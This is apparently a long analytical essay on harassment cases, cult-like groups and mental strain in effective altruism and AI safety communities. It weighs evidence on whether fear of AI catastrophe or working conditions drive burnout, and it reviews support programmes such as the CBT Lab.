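One woman told TIME about an influential man whose role included steering promising students towards sought-after jobs. He had arranged for her to fly to Britain for an interview, and she was surprised to learn she would be staying in his home. When she arrived, she said, he told her he needed to masturbate before seeing her. Soon after the article came out, a trustee of Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, publicly said he was the man. He apologised, said he had failed to appreciate how much power he held, and resigned from the board.

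In 2021 someone had brought Wise, at the Centre, information about his possible misconduct a few years earlier. She took some steps but, as far as she and her manager remember, passed on few details. The rest of her team learned more only after the article appeared. The charity's boards then had an outside firm investigate and published conclusions, but they left out much of the evidence, partly because some of the women would have been easy to identify. Readers therefore had to trust the boards' summary of a case about a board member.

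The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, was already looking into Effective Ventures because of its links to FTX. It later concluded that the charity had fallen below the expected standard in several areas, including how it managed conflicts of interest, but had since corrected the problems. It found no deliberate wrongdoing.

A later case bears on whether the Centre had improved. In November 2024 a male employee wrote a document about a female colleague who had survived a rape, unconnected with work, a few months earlier. By her account, the document described the attack in sexual terms, speculated about her mental health and mentioned that he had twice asked her out. He sent it to the chief executive, human resources, his manager and two others. At least 11 people in an organisation of about 50 eventually had access to it. Nobody officially told her it existed,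 and she heard about it from another colleague who was afraid of getting into trouble.

She made a formal complaint nine months later. She was already being treated for post-traumatic stress, and she says that in those months she had nightmares about new documents, froze when she met the man and sometimes skipped lunch to avoid the cafeteria. Outside lawyers decided in October 2025 that the document amounted to harassment. The Centre then proposed a no-contact order, though both would still work in the same office and be invited to the same events, and she resigned.

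She also appealed to the board. A second investigator found that the document was sexual harassment under British equality law and that the Centre had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The man had said he was only exploring whether to keep working there. Staff told the investigator that people at the Centre valued very candid conversations with their managers, but the investigator didn't accept this as a mitigating factor.

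By the time the appeal ended, the man had left. The chief executive apologised in writing, and the Centre hired an experienced human resources manager, introduced a policy on personal relationships at work and paid her a settlement without asking her to stay silent. The public account is hers, but it quotes the investigator's findings and credits the Centre for what it did well. She can't tell whether the Centre changed its mind because of the findings or because she planned to publish. The Centre had already rewritten its harassment policy once, after mishandling an earlier case that became public. A clearer policy would probably have made little difference, since several of the people responsible for taking complaints had received the document themselves.

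### What the community health team can do

Wise belonged to the Centre's community health team, which people can approach in confidence about harassment, conflict or someone's worrying behaviour. The team gives advice, talks to the people involved if the person complaining agrees, and warns event organisers when it thinks it should. It can also bar people from the Centre's own conferences. In a 2022 post Wise described weighing the harm to an accused person if the complaint is inaccurate against the harm to others if it is accurate. She preferred to impose restrictions as privately as possible. This protects people who are falsely accused, but someone choosing a housemate may never hear about an accurate complaint against that person.

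The team has little power outside the Centre. It can't make witnesses talk, evict a tenant or dismiss another organisation's employee, and someone it bars from a conference can still attend the party afterwards. The movement also has no membership list to remove anyone from. A complainant who wants to stay anonymous may refuse to let the team tell the accused person what the allegation is, which leaves that person unable to respond to it.

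The team's position inside the Centre creates other problems. The trustee who resigned in 2023 had helped oversee the charity that employed the team. In the later case, the woman asked the team for help and understood that it tried to step in, but the Centre told it to stay out of a human resources matter. Someone with a complaint about a powerful person at the Centre therefore has good reason to go to an outside lawyer or the police first.

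Wise told TIME that she had received about 20 complaints a year for seven years, some about uncomfortable comments and some about serious harassment. Those roughly 140 complaints show that harm does occur. Estimating how often it occurs requires knowing the share of incidents people report and the number of people in the community, and nobody has either number. The table uses some invented values for both and treats each complaint as one incident.

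| Share of incidents reported | Incidents a year | Per 1,000 people in a community of 5,000 | Per 1,000 people in a community of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 8 | 2 |
| 20% | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| 5% | 400 | 80 | 20 |

All six rates are consistent with the same 20 complaints, though the highest is 40 times the lowest. A change in the number of complaints is just as ambiguous. If incidents fell from 100 to 70 a year while the share reported doubled from 20% to 40%, complaints would rise from 20 to 28 even though the community had become safer.

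### Leverage Research

The best-known accounts of psychological harm came out in October 2021. Zoe Curzi published a long essay about her two and a half years as a member of Leverage Research. Geoff Anders had founded Leverage in 2011 to study psychology and society and use what it learned to improve the world on a very large scale. Leverage also organised the first EA Summit. The original group had broken up by the time Curzi wrote.

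Leverage members held long sessions meant to uncover each other's hidden beliefs and remove mental obstacles. Curzi wrote that the people running these sessions could also have authority over a member's work, so a supervisor might know an employee's most private fears. Many members also lived together. She described a widespread belief that Leverage might be the only group with a workable plan to save the world, which made leaving feel like a betrayal of everyone. Near the end, some members came to fear that others were harming them through invisible mental influence, and spoke of "demons". Curzi had symptoms of post-traumatic stress for a long time after she left.

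Anders responded with a public letter expressing sympathy and promising transparency and support for former members. Leverage later held an inquiry into what it called mixed and negative experiences, and published its findings. But when an organisation investigates itself, it chooses the questions, and former members who distrust it may refuse to answer.

Other former members remembered Leverage differently. One of them, Cathleen, defended it at length in her essay "In Defense of Attempting Hard Things" and described how painful the public criticism had been for people who valued their time there. Leverage was divided into smaller groups with different leaders and methods, so two members could honestly give opposite reports. Cathleen's good experience is therefore no evidence that Curzi invented hers, though most members may not have suffered as Curzi did.

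### Jessica Taylor on MIRI and CFAR

A few days later Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, published an essay modelled on Curzi's. She wrote that most of what people found disturbing about Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR. She described secrecy about research, a fear that careless talk about AI could help destroy the world, and pressure from the belief that little time was left. In 2017 she went into hospital with a psychotic episode, during which she believed that she was intrinsically evil and had done enormous damage to the world. She also described breakdowns and suicides among other people in the wider social circle.

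Part of this is easy to confirm, since MIRI announced in 2018 that it would keep most new research private by default, though Taylor had left by then. The argument was mostly about what had caused the breakdowns. Many LessWrong readers objected that by following Curzi's essay so closely, Taylor implied that MIRI had done similar things to its staff, when she hadn't accused it of anything like Leverage's psychological sessions. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist, proposed that several of the cases were better explained by a group of friends outside MIRI who had their own unsettling ideas and an interest in psychedelic drugs. Taylor disputed this, and he later amended some of his comments after speaking to one of the people concerned.

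Counting the cases doesn't settle the argument, because the number expected by chance depends on how many people are counted as part of Taylor's circle. If about 50 in every 100,000 young adults have a first psychotic episode in a given year, chance would produce an average of half a case among 200 people followed for five years. Five cases would then be ten times the expected number, but they would match the expected number in a group of 2,000. Taylor's circle had no fixed membership, and people decided who belonged to it only after they knew who had become ill.

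Events at work can also cause illness in someone who was already vulnerable to psychosis. Such a person might have stayed well in a job where nobody asked her to consider whether her thoughts could end the world. Taylor's essay is good evidence of what frightened her and how few people she felt able to tell, but much weaker evidence of what would have happened to her elsewhere.

### The Zizians

The most extreme case involves a group of perhaps a dozen people whom the press calls the Zizians, after Ziz LaSota, a blogger who moved in Bay Area rationalist circles before turning against them. The group combined militant veganism with elaborate theories about the mind, and some members protested outside a CFAR event in 2019. American authorities have linked people around the group to six deaths between 2022 and 2025. The dead were a landlord in California, a couple in Pennsylvania, a US Border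 Patrol agent and two associates of the group. In 2025 prosecutors charged LaSota with trespassing and weapons offences but not with any of the killings.

The Zizians took some ideas from the rationalists, including the conviction that a few people's choices could decide the fate of the world. Thousands of others read the same blogs and attended the same workshops without hurting anyone. The case shows how extreme a tiny, isolated group can become, but it provides almost no evidence about the risks an ordinary newcomer faces.

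### Conditions the accounts share

Many of these accounts describe people whose job, home and friends all depended on the same small circle. Someone who reports her landlord risks her room, and if the landlord's housemates are her friends and one of them reviews grant applications, she also risks her friendships and her work. This is why so many of the women asked TIME for anonymity. A false rumour can harm an accused person just as much.

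Very high stakes can make a complaint seem petty. One woman told a reporter in 2023 that when she asked about male leaders' alleged sexual misconduct, her peers dismissed it as a minor flaw next to the threat from AI. That year, a man said he had left his doctorate at Berkeley, stopped planning for retirement and drifted away from friends who weren't devoted to preventing the end of the world. Looking back, he thought it was easy to manipulate people who believed they were helping to prevent it.

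Dismissing a woman's complaint about a researcher because his work might prevent human extinction ignores what she might achieve. Suppose he has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction. With eight billion people alive, that is equivalent to saving 8,000 lives on average. But Joseph was starting out in AI research too, and if she had the same chance, driving her away would lose another 8,000. If he drives away three such women, keeping him is a clear loss even by this calculation. The people most inclined to reason this way also tend to be his friends, who know his work well and have never read hers.

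The third condition is youth. Joseph began reading effective altruist blogs at 12. Another woman was an undergraduate when she met an older man who was speaking at a conference and had held important positions at two organisations. He invited her to dinner after she answered his maths questions correctly. People that young have no earlier job to compare with, and may take a strange demand as a sign that the group is unusual and important.

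These conditions make it harder to refuse, complain or leave. Whether they also produce more abuse is less certain, because nobody has compared similar groups with and without them. Hundreds of people in these communities have shared houses with colleagues, and reporters have little reason to cover the houses where everyone got on reasonably well.

### Staff on leave at the UK AI Security Institute

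The Financial Times published the first prominent news report of burnout among AI safety staff on 22 September 2026. It said that several employees of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the most advanced AI models, had taken leave because of mental health difficulties or had received professional counselling. *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* ("Are we making a monster?"; 이, 2026), a South Korean newspaper's summary of the report, cites four people familiar with the matter, who attributed these problems to the intense testing before each new model's release. They also said that staff were struggling with AI spreading and improving faster than expected.

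Four sources make it very likely that some people at the institute were unwell, but they give little indication of how many. "Several" could mean four people or twelve, which would be 2% or 6% of an organisation of 200. The description also covers both someone on sick leave for three months and someone who saw a counsellor twice. To interpret either percentage, readers would need to know the period it covers and have a comparison, such as the leave taken in another government office with hard deadlines.

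The causes are even harder to establish from outside. Colleagues can see that someone is away, but only that person and perhaps a doctor know why, and even they may not be sure. In the weeks before a release, an employee works late to meet a fixed deadline and also sees firsthand what the new model can do, so the two pressures come at the same time.

The Korean headline also changed the story. It describes AI developers taking sick leave and quitting one after another, although the institute tests models that other organisations build. Someone who read only the headline would get a different idea of who was ill and how many people were affected.

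### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Two weeks before that report, on 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years in AI research, first at OpenAI. He wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, "but I hear the same people express fear privately". He later told the BBC that his former colleagues were "genuinely frightened".

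His claim about what people believe has good support. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that two senior colleagues publicly backed it while still working at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Neither had an obvious reason to exaggerate, since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

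The claim about private fear rests mostly on Coxon's word, and Open's *‘AI could kill us all’* points out that nobody can independently verify it. Hubinger and Marks confirmed that they and others think the danger is real, but a person can put the risk at 10% and work on reducing it without feeling afraid. Carlsmith, for example, describes believing in AI risk without feeling it. Coxon was also at Anthropic for only four months, which is long enough to hear frightened people talk but not to learn how most of a large company feels.

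In The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026), the former Anthropic researcher said that some of his colleagues were quietly making backup plans, and that some were thinking of buying rural property in case society became unstable. Actual purchases would be better evidence of fear. He said most researchers still believed in the technology's benefits, such as progress against disease, but worried that something terrible might happen first.

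Anthropic's employees have to stay for six months before they own any of their shares, and Coxon left two months short of that, as he told Axios in *Scoop* (2026). Because he gave up those shares, it is harder to dismiss his warning as an attempt to raise the company's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had criticised OpenAI just as publicly. His decision to leave early is evidence that he was sincere, though it doesn't make him a better judge of how other people felt.

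He accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself and said neither was acting responsibly. He also told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared competition would lead it to cut corners later. Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. This reply addresses his criticism of the company's conduct but not his description of its staff.

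Other critics also responded to the forecast without addressing the fear. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said that asking Coxon about extinction was like asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change. Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia reportedly dismissed the warnings outright. They may be right that building AI models doesn't qualify someone to predict the end of humanity, but someone who does that work can credibly report whether their colleagues are scared.

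Coxon said he left because of safety and the race between companies, and did not mention being burned out. Counting him as a case of burnout would confuse deciding what work is right with being unable to keep working. Both can happen together, and people who leave for one reason may give the other, since it is easier to announce that you quit on principle than that you were exhausted.

His post had more than 115 million views within about a day. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, describe how public attention to AI risk surged in the following days and grew further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. After such a story, editors want similar ones, and staff who have kept quiet may be more willing to talk. The number of reports can therefore rise sharply even if nobody's health has changed. An anonymous survey of everyone at an AI company or testing institute, including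 people who had recently left, would show how widespread the fear and exhaustion are, and repeating it would show whether they were growing.

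## Whether fear of catastrophe or working conditions cause the strain

Staff at the UK AI Security Institute faced fixed deadlines and alarming new models in the same weeks, so it was hard to tell which had made people ill. Across AI safety, it is similarly hard to tell whether people are strained because they believe AI could soon kill everyone, or because many of them are young, ambitious people on short contracts who work long hours and compete for the same few jobs. The cause matters because a longer grant would help someone worn out by applying for the next one much more than someone who lies awake thinking about extinction.

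If fear is the main cause, strain should be worst among people who think catastrophe is likely and close. It should persist when they move into secure jobs, and it should get worse after frightening news even when nothing at work has changed. If working conditions are the main cause, two colleagues with the same forecast should feel quite different when one has a permanent post and the other has four months of funding left. People with equally insecure careers in fields unrelated to catastrophe should also be about as strained.

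The two causes can also combine. A researcher may work seventy hours a week because she expects AI to transform the world by 2029, but a good manager could still limit her hours.

### The comparison with academics

In August 2026 a commenter on the EA Forum compared the results of Greenberg's strain survey with figures for PhD students and postdocs that an AI model had found. The commenter, who doesn't work in AI safety, suspected that the field had simply recreated a familiar kind of high-pressure workplace.

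| Problem | Greenberg's survey | Academics | What the academic figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off | 68% | 78% | PhD students who ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% | Australian PhD students with frequent imposter thoughts |
| Burnout | 59% | 60% | Psychology students at one Canadian university |
| Anxiety | 54% | 39% or 17% | Symptoms of an anxiety disorder |
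| Loneliness | 32% | 24% | Berlin doctoral researchers who were severely lonely |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 27% or 24% | Symptoms of depression |
| Considered leaving | 45% | 51% | Postdocs who gave mental health as the reason |

Almost every row compares answers to different questions, though the two columns look alike. The 51% comes from a survey by the journal Nature, which asked more than 7,600 postdocs in June and July 2020 whether they had considered leaving research because of work-related mental health concerns. Greenberg's 45% also includes people who had thought only of cutting back. But the postdocs answered in the first months of the pandemic, when universities were freezing recruitment and six in ten thought COVID-19 had damaged their career prospects.

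The commenter credited the 39% and 27% to the same postdoc survey, but Nature's editorial on the results gives neither figure. It reports that 23% of respondents had sought help for anxiety or depression caused by their work and another 26% wanted help but hadn't sought it.

The other two figures for anxiety and depression are sound. Satinsky, Kimura and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of depression, anxiety, and suicidal ideation*, pooled earlier studies and estimated that 24% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms of depression and 17% of anxiety. Estimates of depression from individual studies ranged from 10% to 47%. The screening questionnaires behind these figures find about twice as many cases of depression as a clinician's interview would, so the true rate may be nearer 12%. Greenberg's respondents didn't have to reach any threshold to tick "anxiety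 or worry", which may entirely explain why 54% did.

Loneliness rates have the same problem. *Doctoral researchers' mental health and PhD training satisfaction* (Naumann, Matyjek and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 222 people in Berlin during a strict lockdown in early 2021, and 24% scored as severely or very severely lonely. Many more would presumably have ticked a box marked "loneliness or isolation". Only 4% of the same people passed the threshold for anxiety, far below the pooled 17%, so a rate can depend more on the questionnaire than on the profession.

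The two burnout figures, 59% and 60%, are both weak, and their closeness is a coincidence. *The Mental Health and Well-Being of Master's and Doctoral Psychology Students* (Park, Sibalis and Jamieson, 2021) had 62 respondents, so its margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way. It counted students who met a questionnaire's criteria for burnout, whereas Greenberg counted anyone with some experience of it.

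The 78% for work–life balance comes from Nature's 2019 survey of PhD students. The commenter added that 49% of them reported a long-hours culture. *Stress and uncertainty drag down student satisfaction* (Woolston, 2022) gives the wording of that question in a later survey. It asked about a long-hours culture "at my university", so a student could agree without working long hours. In the later survey, 41% said they were very concerned about keeping a decent work–life balance, barely half the 78% from a different question about the same worry.

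Imposter syndrome is the only problem that seems clearly more common in Greenberg's survey than among the Australian PhD students, at 60% against 42%, but the two figures may not be comparable. The commenter also reported that more than 26% of the Australian students had serious or intense imposter thoughts. The most widely used questionnaire puts each person in one of four bands, from few imposter feelings to intense ones. If the 42% and the 26% are separate bands, 68% of the students had frequent or intense imposter thoughts, which is higher than the 60% in Greenberg's survey. *Exploring relationships between self-compassion, impostor phenomenon, and mental health among doctoral students* also cites a high estimate, from a review in which 50–75% of doctoral students had elevated imposter feelings. The Australian study, *A study into the mental health of PhD students in Australia* (Mills,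 Read and colleagues, 2024), found that imposter thoughts, perfectionism and loneliness strongly predicted depression and anxiety, and none of these three predictors requires a belief that the world is ending.

A larger benchmark, *Prevalence and severity of mental health problems in early-career researchers* (Dreisörner, Goetz and colleagues, June 2026), combined 148 studies of nearly 140,000 PhD students and postdocs. About 30% had elevated symptoms of depression and about 30% had elevated symptoms of anxiety, several times the rates among other people their age, according to Optics and Photonics News' *A Mental Health Crisis in Academia?*. An earlier version of the analysis, *Prevalence and Severity of Psychological Distress Among Early-Career Researchers*, found lower rates in better studies and in those that sampled at random or surveyed everyone. Greenberg used an open call instead,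 so his figures are probably too high as well.

This rules out the argument that the strain in Greenberg's survey is so extreme that only fear of extinction could explain it, because many biologists and historians are under similar strain. That similarity doesn't show that the causes are the same.

The commenter also warned that the fear explanation is flattering, because it lets people attribute ordinary overwork to the importance of their cause. That is a good reason to check the explanation, though it may still be true. The explanation also suits employers, who can blame fear of catastrophe for strain caused by bad management.

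### Whether AI safety jobs are better

Someone replied that the comparison with academia supports the fear explanation. Academics have bad pay, no job security and too many PhDs for the available posts. This person argued that AI safety has plenty of money and lacks those problems, yet its people report similar or worse anxiety, imposter syndrome and loneliness. The person concluded that something else must be causing the strain, most likely daily contact with catastrophic risk.

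The reasoning works only if AI safety jobs are more secure than academic ones, and the first commenter replied with evidence that they aren't. The field's money doesn't reach everyone trying to enter it, and many newcomers piece together short fellowships and grants. A postdoc's contract usually lasts a year or more, so a fellow with a three-month place may be less secure than the academics in the comparison. Nobody has published a count of how many people in the field have permanent jobs.

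The commenter conceded that some fellowships pay well. A well-paid fellow can save for a gap between posts, which many doctoral students can't do. But even well-paid fellows may not know where they will live next spring. The counter-reply defeats the argument that AI safety lacks academia's stresses. As the commenter admitted, it leaves open how much fear adds to the strain.

### Following PhD students before and after they start

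Surveys of academics, like surveys of people in AI safety, measure people only once they are already in the job. Two Swedish studies avoided this weakness by using national medical records.

Keloharju, Knüpfer and colleagues (2024), in *PhD studies hurt mental health, but less than previously feared*, followed 3,407 people who started a PhD between 2009 and 2011, from four years before they started to four years after. The comparison group was people who finished a master's degree in the same years and did not go on to a PhD. In a given year, 6.7% of the PhD students received a diagnosis or medication for depression, compared with 5.6% of the others. The two groups had shown similar trends before the PhDs began, and the whole gap appeared afterwards.

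The gap is 1.1 percentage points, or about one extra person in ninety each year. On these figures, roughly five in six of the PhD students treated for depression would have been treated even if they had never enrolled (5.6 ÷ 6.7). Many people who need treatment don't get it, so the researchers adjusted their 6.7% to make it comparable with questionnaire estimates. The adjusted figure was 10.4%, less than half of the 24% that Satinsky and colleagues had estimated.

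Bergvall, Fernström and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of PhD studies on mental health*, looked at prescriptions for all Swedish PhD students. Before starting, future students used psychiatric medication about as much as similar people with a master's degree. Their use had risen by 40% by the fifth year, then fell notably after that, when most students graduate. In Lund University's *PhD studies may trigger mental health problems*, the researchers conclude that the studies themselves are probably the main cause, more than the kind of people who enrol.

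These studies are much better evidence than any survey in the forum exchange. They show that intellectual work under constant judgement can damage people's mental health without any fear of extinction, and that many recover when it ends. Swedish PhD students are also employees with paid parental leave and the right to change supervisor, so the harm occurred under fairly good conditions. Most AI safety fellows have fewer protections. The studies can't show that the same harm occurs in AI safety, but anyone who attributes all of the field's strain to fear has to explain why this kind of work wouldn't cause some of it.

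### People who fear a catastrophe but don't work on it

Studies of the public can test the effect of fear more or less separately from working conditions, since most people who worry about a catastrophe have ordinary jobs. The best-known example, *Climate anxiety in children and young people* (Caroline Hickman and colleagues, 2021), surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Of these, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, 56% agreed that humanity is doomed, and 45% said their feelings about climate change were harming their daily lives.

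Very few of these people could have been on climate fellowships, so a frightening belief can apparently upset people on its own. But respondents were judging the effect of their own feelings just after answering a series of questions about climate change. Reported harm also tended to be greater in poorer countries that climate change had already hit harder, where some people may have been describing their experience of a flood rather than fear about the future.

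Emma Sciberras and Julian Fernando tracked more than 2,000 Australian adolescents for eight years, from the age of 10 or 11. Those who had worried a lot about climate change throughout had more symptoms of depression at 18 or 19 than those with moderate worry, but those whose worry had grown did not. If learning about the danger were enough to make teenagers depressed, the group whose worry grew should have had more symptoms too. Perhaps the children who were already very worried at the start would otherwise have been anxious about something else.

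Fear of nuclear war is an older parallel. Greenberg drew this parallel in the interview with Rodriguez, recalling that in the early 1960s people were deeply afraid that nuclear weapons would destroy the world. That fear returned two decades later. In national surveys by Jerald Bachman and his colleagues, the share of male American high-school seniors who often worried about nuclear war rose from about 7% in 1976 to about 31% in 1982.

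Researchers disagreed about how much this worry harmed people. The psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed the evidence on adults in 1987 and concluded that most expected to die if a nuclear war came, but seldom worried about one and did little to prevent it. The psychiatrist Robert Coles, who interviewed children across the United States, found intense nuclear fears mainly in well-off families who were active against nuclear weapons. AI safety researchers who live with colleagues are in a rather similar position to these children, because they too can hear about the danger every day at home.

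A Finnish study is the best evidence that fear of catastrophe can cause strain. Kari Poikolainen and colleagues questioned high-school students around the time of the 1991 Gulf War and assessed some of them again five years later. Those who had often feared nuclear war were about twice as likely to have a common mental disorder. The researchers adjusted for several other risk factors, but teenagers who often fear nuclear war may differ from their classmates in ways the study didn't measure.

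Research on existential fear of AI is newer and weaker. *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence* (2024) surveyed 300 people in Saudi Arabia and found that 96% reported a fear of death connected with AI and 93% an anxiety about meaninglessness. Those figures are hard to believe as a measure of distress. When nearly everyone agrees with a questionnaire's statements, researchers can't use the answers to tell someone who sleeps badly because of AI from someone who finds the topic a bit creepy, or to learn whether the first person is in worse health.

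### Why so many people expect extinction and seem calm

SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov survey from October 2025 in which 53% of 1,770 American adults thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. In mid-September 2026, just after Coxon's resignation, a poll for POLITICO found that 63% of 2,064 adults saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI will someday do so.

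The rise from 53% to 63% may not be real, because the questions differ. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could reasonably call it moderate and also say the outcome is unlikely. When asked about extinction in the later poll, 26% of Americans chose "moderate", 20% "significant" and a remarkable 17% "almost certain".

SmarterArticles contrasts these answers with how little people do. The largest protest focused on AI safety, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. In the YouGov survey, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. The article also notes that AI wasn't among the 16 worries in a Gallup survey in March, but this proves little because Gallup chose the categories.

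Neither extinction poll seems to have measured distress. People can be upset about AI without protesting, so the public may be less calm than it looks. Still, if believing in the danger were enough to cause the kind of strain Greenberg found, tens of millions of Americans should show it, and therapists' reports of AI anxiety so far don't suggest anything on that scale.

Answering a poll takes a few seconds. "Someday" gives no date, and a nurse who chooses "significant" has a ward to look after and may not think about the question again for a month. A safety researcher often has a particular year in mind for the catastrophe and reads about it all day. She also believes her work might affect the outcome, so she can feel guilty as well as afraid. Some of these differences come from how strongly each person holds the belief, but others come from the researcher's job, which keeps her thinking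 about the catastrophe and makes her partly responsible for preventing it.

One person in the forum discussion felt much worse when trying to help with AI safety than they had during years of caring about poverty and animal welfare, terrible problems that the world also neglects. Trying to help made the same sadness visceral. The comparison is useful because the person's personality stayed the same while the cause changed. But they lived outside the main hubs and found very little support or understanding there, so isolation may account for some of the difference.

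### Testers who see disturbing material

Red-teaming harms some people who work on AI safety in a third way, by exposing them to disturbing material. Red-teamers try to make AI models produce dangerous or disgusting output so that developers can prevent it. A tester might spend a morning posing as a white supremacist to see whether the model will write racist propaganda, then document the result and start again. Two people who had done such work wrote in the *Boston Globe* that they would remember one image of a dead face for far too long.

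Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that the strain of red-teaming AI systems is a workplace hazard. Red-teamers have reported nightmares, intrusive thoughts, lasting guilt and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Content moderators, who review violent and abusive posts for social media companies, report many of the same problems. In a survey of 188 moderators, those who saw distressing material more often were also more distressed. Red-teamers have the added burden of helping to create such material. In a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, people who gave electric shocks to a character they knew was artificial still showed physical signs of stress, though less so when the character communicated only by text.

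Gruesome images can distress testers whatever they believe about extinction. Someone who thinks AI is harmless can have nightmares about a picture, and would probably improve after moving to another task. A colleague who tests whether a model can copy itself to another computer may never see anything gruesome and still go home terrified. Not every red-teamer suffers, though. Those in a study by Anthropic felt positive about their tasks.

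The reply in the forum exchange suggested that people working on catastrophic risk might develop something like vicarious trauma, the harm that therapists and rescue workers can experience from exposure to other people's suffering. The concept fits red-teamers, but it fits policy researchers less well because the people they fear for have not been harmed.

### Anxious people may be more likely to join

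Strain could also be common because people prone to it are more likely to get involved. An anxious student may find it harder to stop thinking about the case for AI risk, and a very conscientious one may feel obliged to act on it, then work until midnight as she did at school. If a fifth of students are prone to anxiety and they are twice as likely as others to join, they will make up a third of newcomers even before they start work.

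In the Swedish records, future PhD students were no less healthy than their peers, which suggests that less healthy people weren't more likely to start PhDs. In British data that Berry presented, earlier mental health problems also didn't explain why doctoral researchers had more symptoms than other working people. AI safety might be different, since people usually enter the field because an argument about disaster gripped them.

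Existing illness can also make the same job more harmful. In Naumann and colleagues' Berlin sample, 16% of PhD students had a diagnosed mental disorder before their PhD, and about half of them received another diagnosis after starting. Of those with no earlier diagnosis, 13% received their first. Because this group was much larger, it accounted for more of the newly diagnosed, about 11 in every 100 students, compared with 8 from the first group. Excluding people with an earlier diagnosis would therefore have been unfair to them and would have prevented fewer than half of the new diagnoses.

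Strain may also change beliefs. Someone who has slept badly for a month can become gloomier about everything, including AI. If a survey finds that people with short timelines are the most distressed, fear could have caused the distress, distress could have shortened their timelines, or an anxious temperament could have caused both. Cause and effect are also hard to separate for working conditions, because people who become ill may lose a permanent job and end up on short grants.

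### A study that could tell them apart

Greenberg's team could start by using data it already has to report results separately for AI safety, animal welfare and community building. This would show whether people who fear extinction report more anxiety than colleagues who don't, but with so few respondents in each group, only a very large difference would be clear.

A proper study would begin before people join. Several fellowship programmes could give all their applicants a short questionnaire on their mental health, past illness, income and working hours, and on how likely they think an AI catastrophe is and how soon it might happen. Applicants to similar short programmes in fields such as public health would answer the same questions. The researchers would then contact everyone each month for two or three years, including those who were rejected or left.

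Monthly answers would show how people respond to events that change their fear but not their working conditions. Coxon's resignation in September 2026 was one such event, since it spread alarm about AI without changing other people's contracts. If fear drives the strain, fellows' sleep and concentration should have worsened that month, and by more than the public health applicants' did. A brief dip followed by recovery would suggest that frightening news upsets people without causing lasting strain.

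Testing whether working conditions cause the strain requires changing them. A funder that can't offer every good fellow a long contract could draw lots, giving half of them two years of funding and the other half the usual six months. The two groups would have similar beliefs about AI and similar temperaments, so a lasting difference in strain would have to come from the contract. To detect a fall in the share reporting serious strain from 45% to 30%, the funder would need about 160 people in each group. At MATS's stipend of $7,680 a month, the extra eighteen months for one group would cost about $22 million, although that money would also pay for research.

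The trial might well find that the two causes reinforce each other. The invented results below show the share of fellows with serious strain.

| | Six months' funding | Two years' funding |
|---|---|---|
| Expects a catastrophe within ten years | 60% | 35% |
| Doesn't | 40% | 30% |

Here long-term funding lowers strain by 25 percentage points among people who fear catastrophe and by 10 among the rest. Fear adds 20 points for people on short-term funding but only five for those on long-term funding, so there would be no single answer to which of the two is the real cause. Detecting this pattern takes about 320 people in each of the four groups, far more than detecting the average effect of a contract. The total is nearly 1,300 fellows, roughly a third to two-thirds as many people as the whole field employs full time.

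## Evaluations of therapy, peer groups and other support

Support can help people before anyone knows what causes their strain. Effective altruists can choose from therapists who know the community, coaches, online peer groups and directories of recommended providers. One short coaching programme has had a randomised trial and the best-known peer groups have had before-and-after surveys, but most other services have little evidence beyond users' comments.

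### How the CBT Lab works

Rethink Wellbeing, a Dutch non-profit founded in 2023 and separate from Rethink Priorities, runs an online group course called the CBT Lab. The course teaches a newer version of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) that adds acceptance and mindfulness. In CBT, people learn to change habits of thought and behaviour that keep a problem going.

Rethink Wellbeing describes a twelve-week programme for winter 2026–27. For the first eight weeks, participants meet online for 90 minutes a week, each with four to six peers and a trained volunteer facilitator. Between sessions they read and practise what they have learned. For example, a participant who never sends drafts because she expects colleagues to despise them might write down that prediction, send a rough draft anyway, and tell the group what happened. Participants then practise on their own for three weeks and meet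 once more in week 12. The programme takes four to five hours a week and is supervised by a clinical psychologist.

The course is free, but participants pay a deposit of up to $200, which they get back if they attend eight of the nine sessions and complete the surveys. The deposit should reduce the number of missing survey answers. It also makes good attendance weaker evidence that people find the sessions useful.

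Participants come from the effective altruism community, and some work at AI safety organisations. Rethink Wellbeing hasn't published separate results for those who do, but a staff member said it would prioritise AI safety in the cohort starting in November 2026. The 2024 course excluded people in acute crisis and people who rated their own social skills as very poor, so its results don't apply to either group.

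### Results before and after

*Effectiveness of “The CBT Lab”, a Guided Group-Based Self-Help Program* (Kuhlmeier, Bernecker and colleagues, 2026) covers 218 participants in three yearly cohorts. Some of the research team run the course. The table shows average changes over twelve weeks. The depression questionnaire is scored from 0 to 24 and the anxiety questionnaire from 0 to 21. Researchers often treat a depression score of 10 as the threshold for probable depression.

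| Cohort | Depression before | Depression after | Change in anxiety | Sessions attended |
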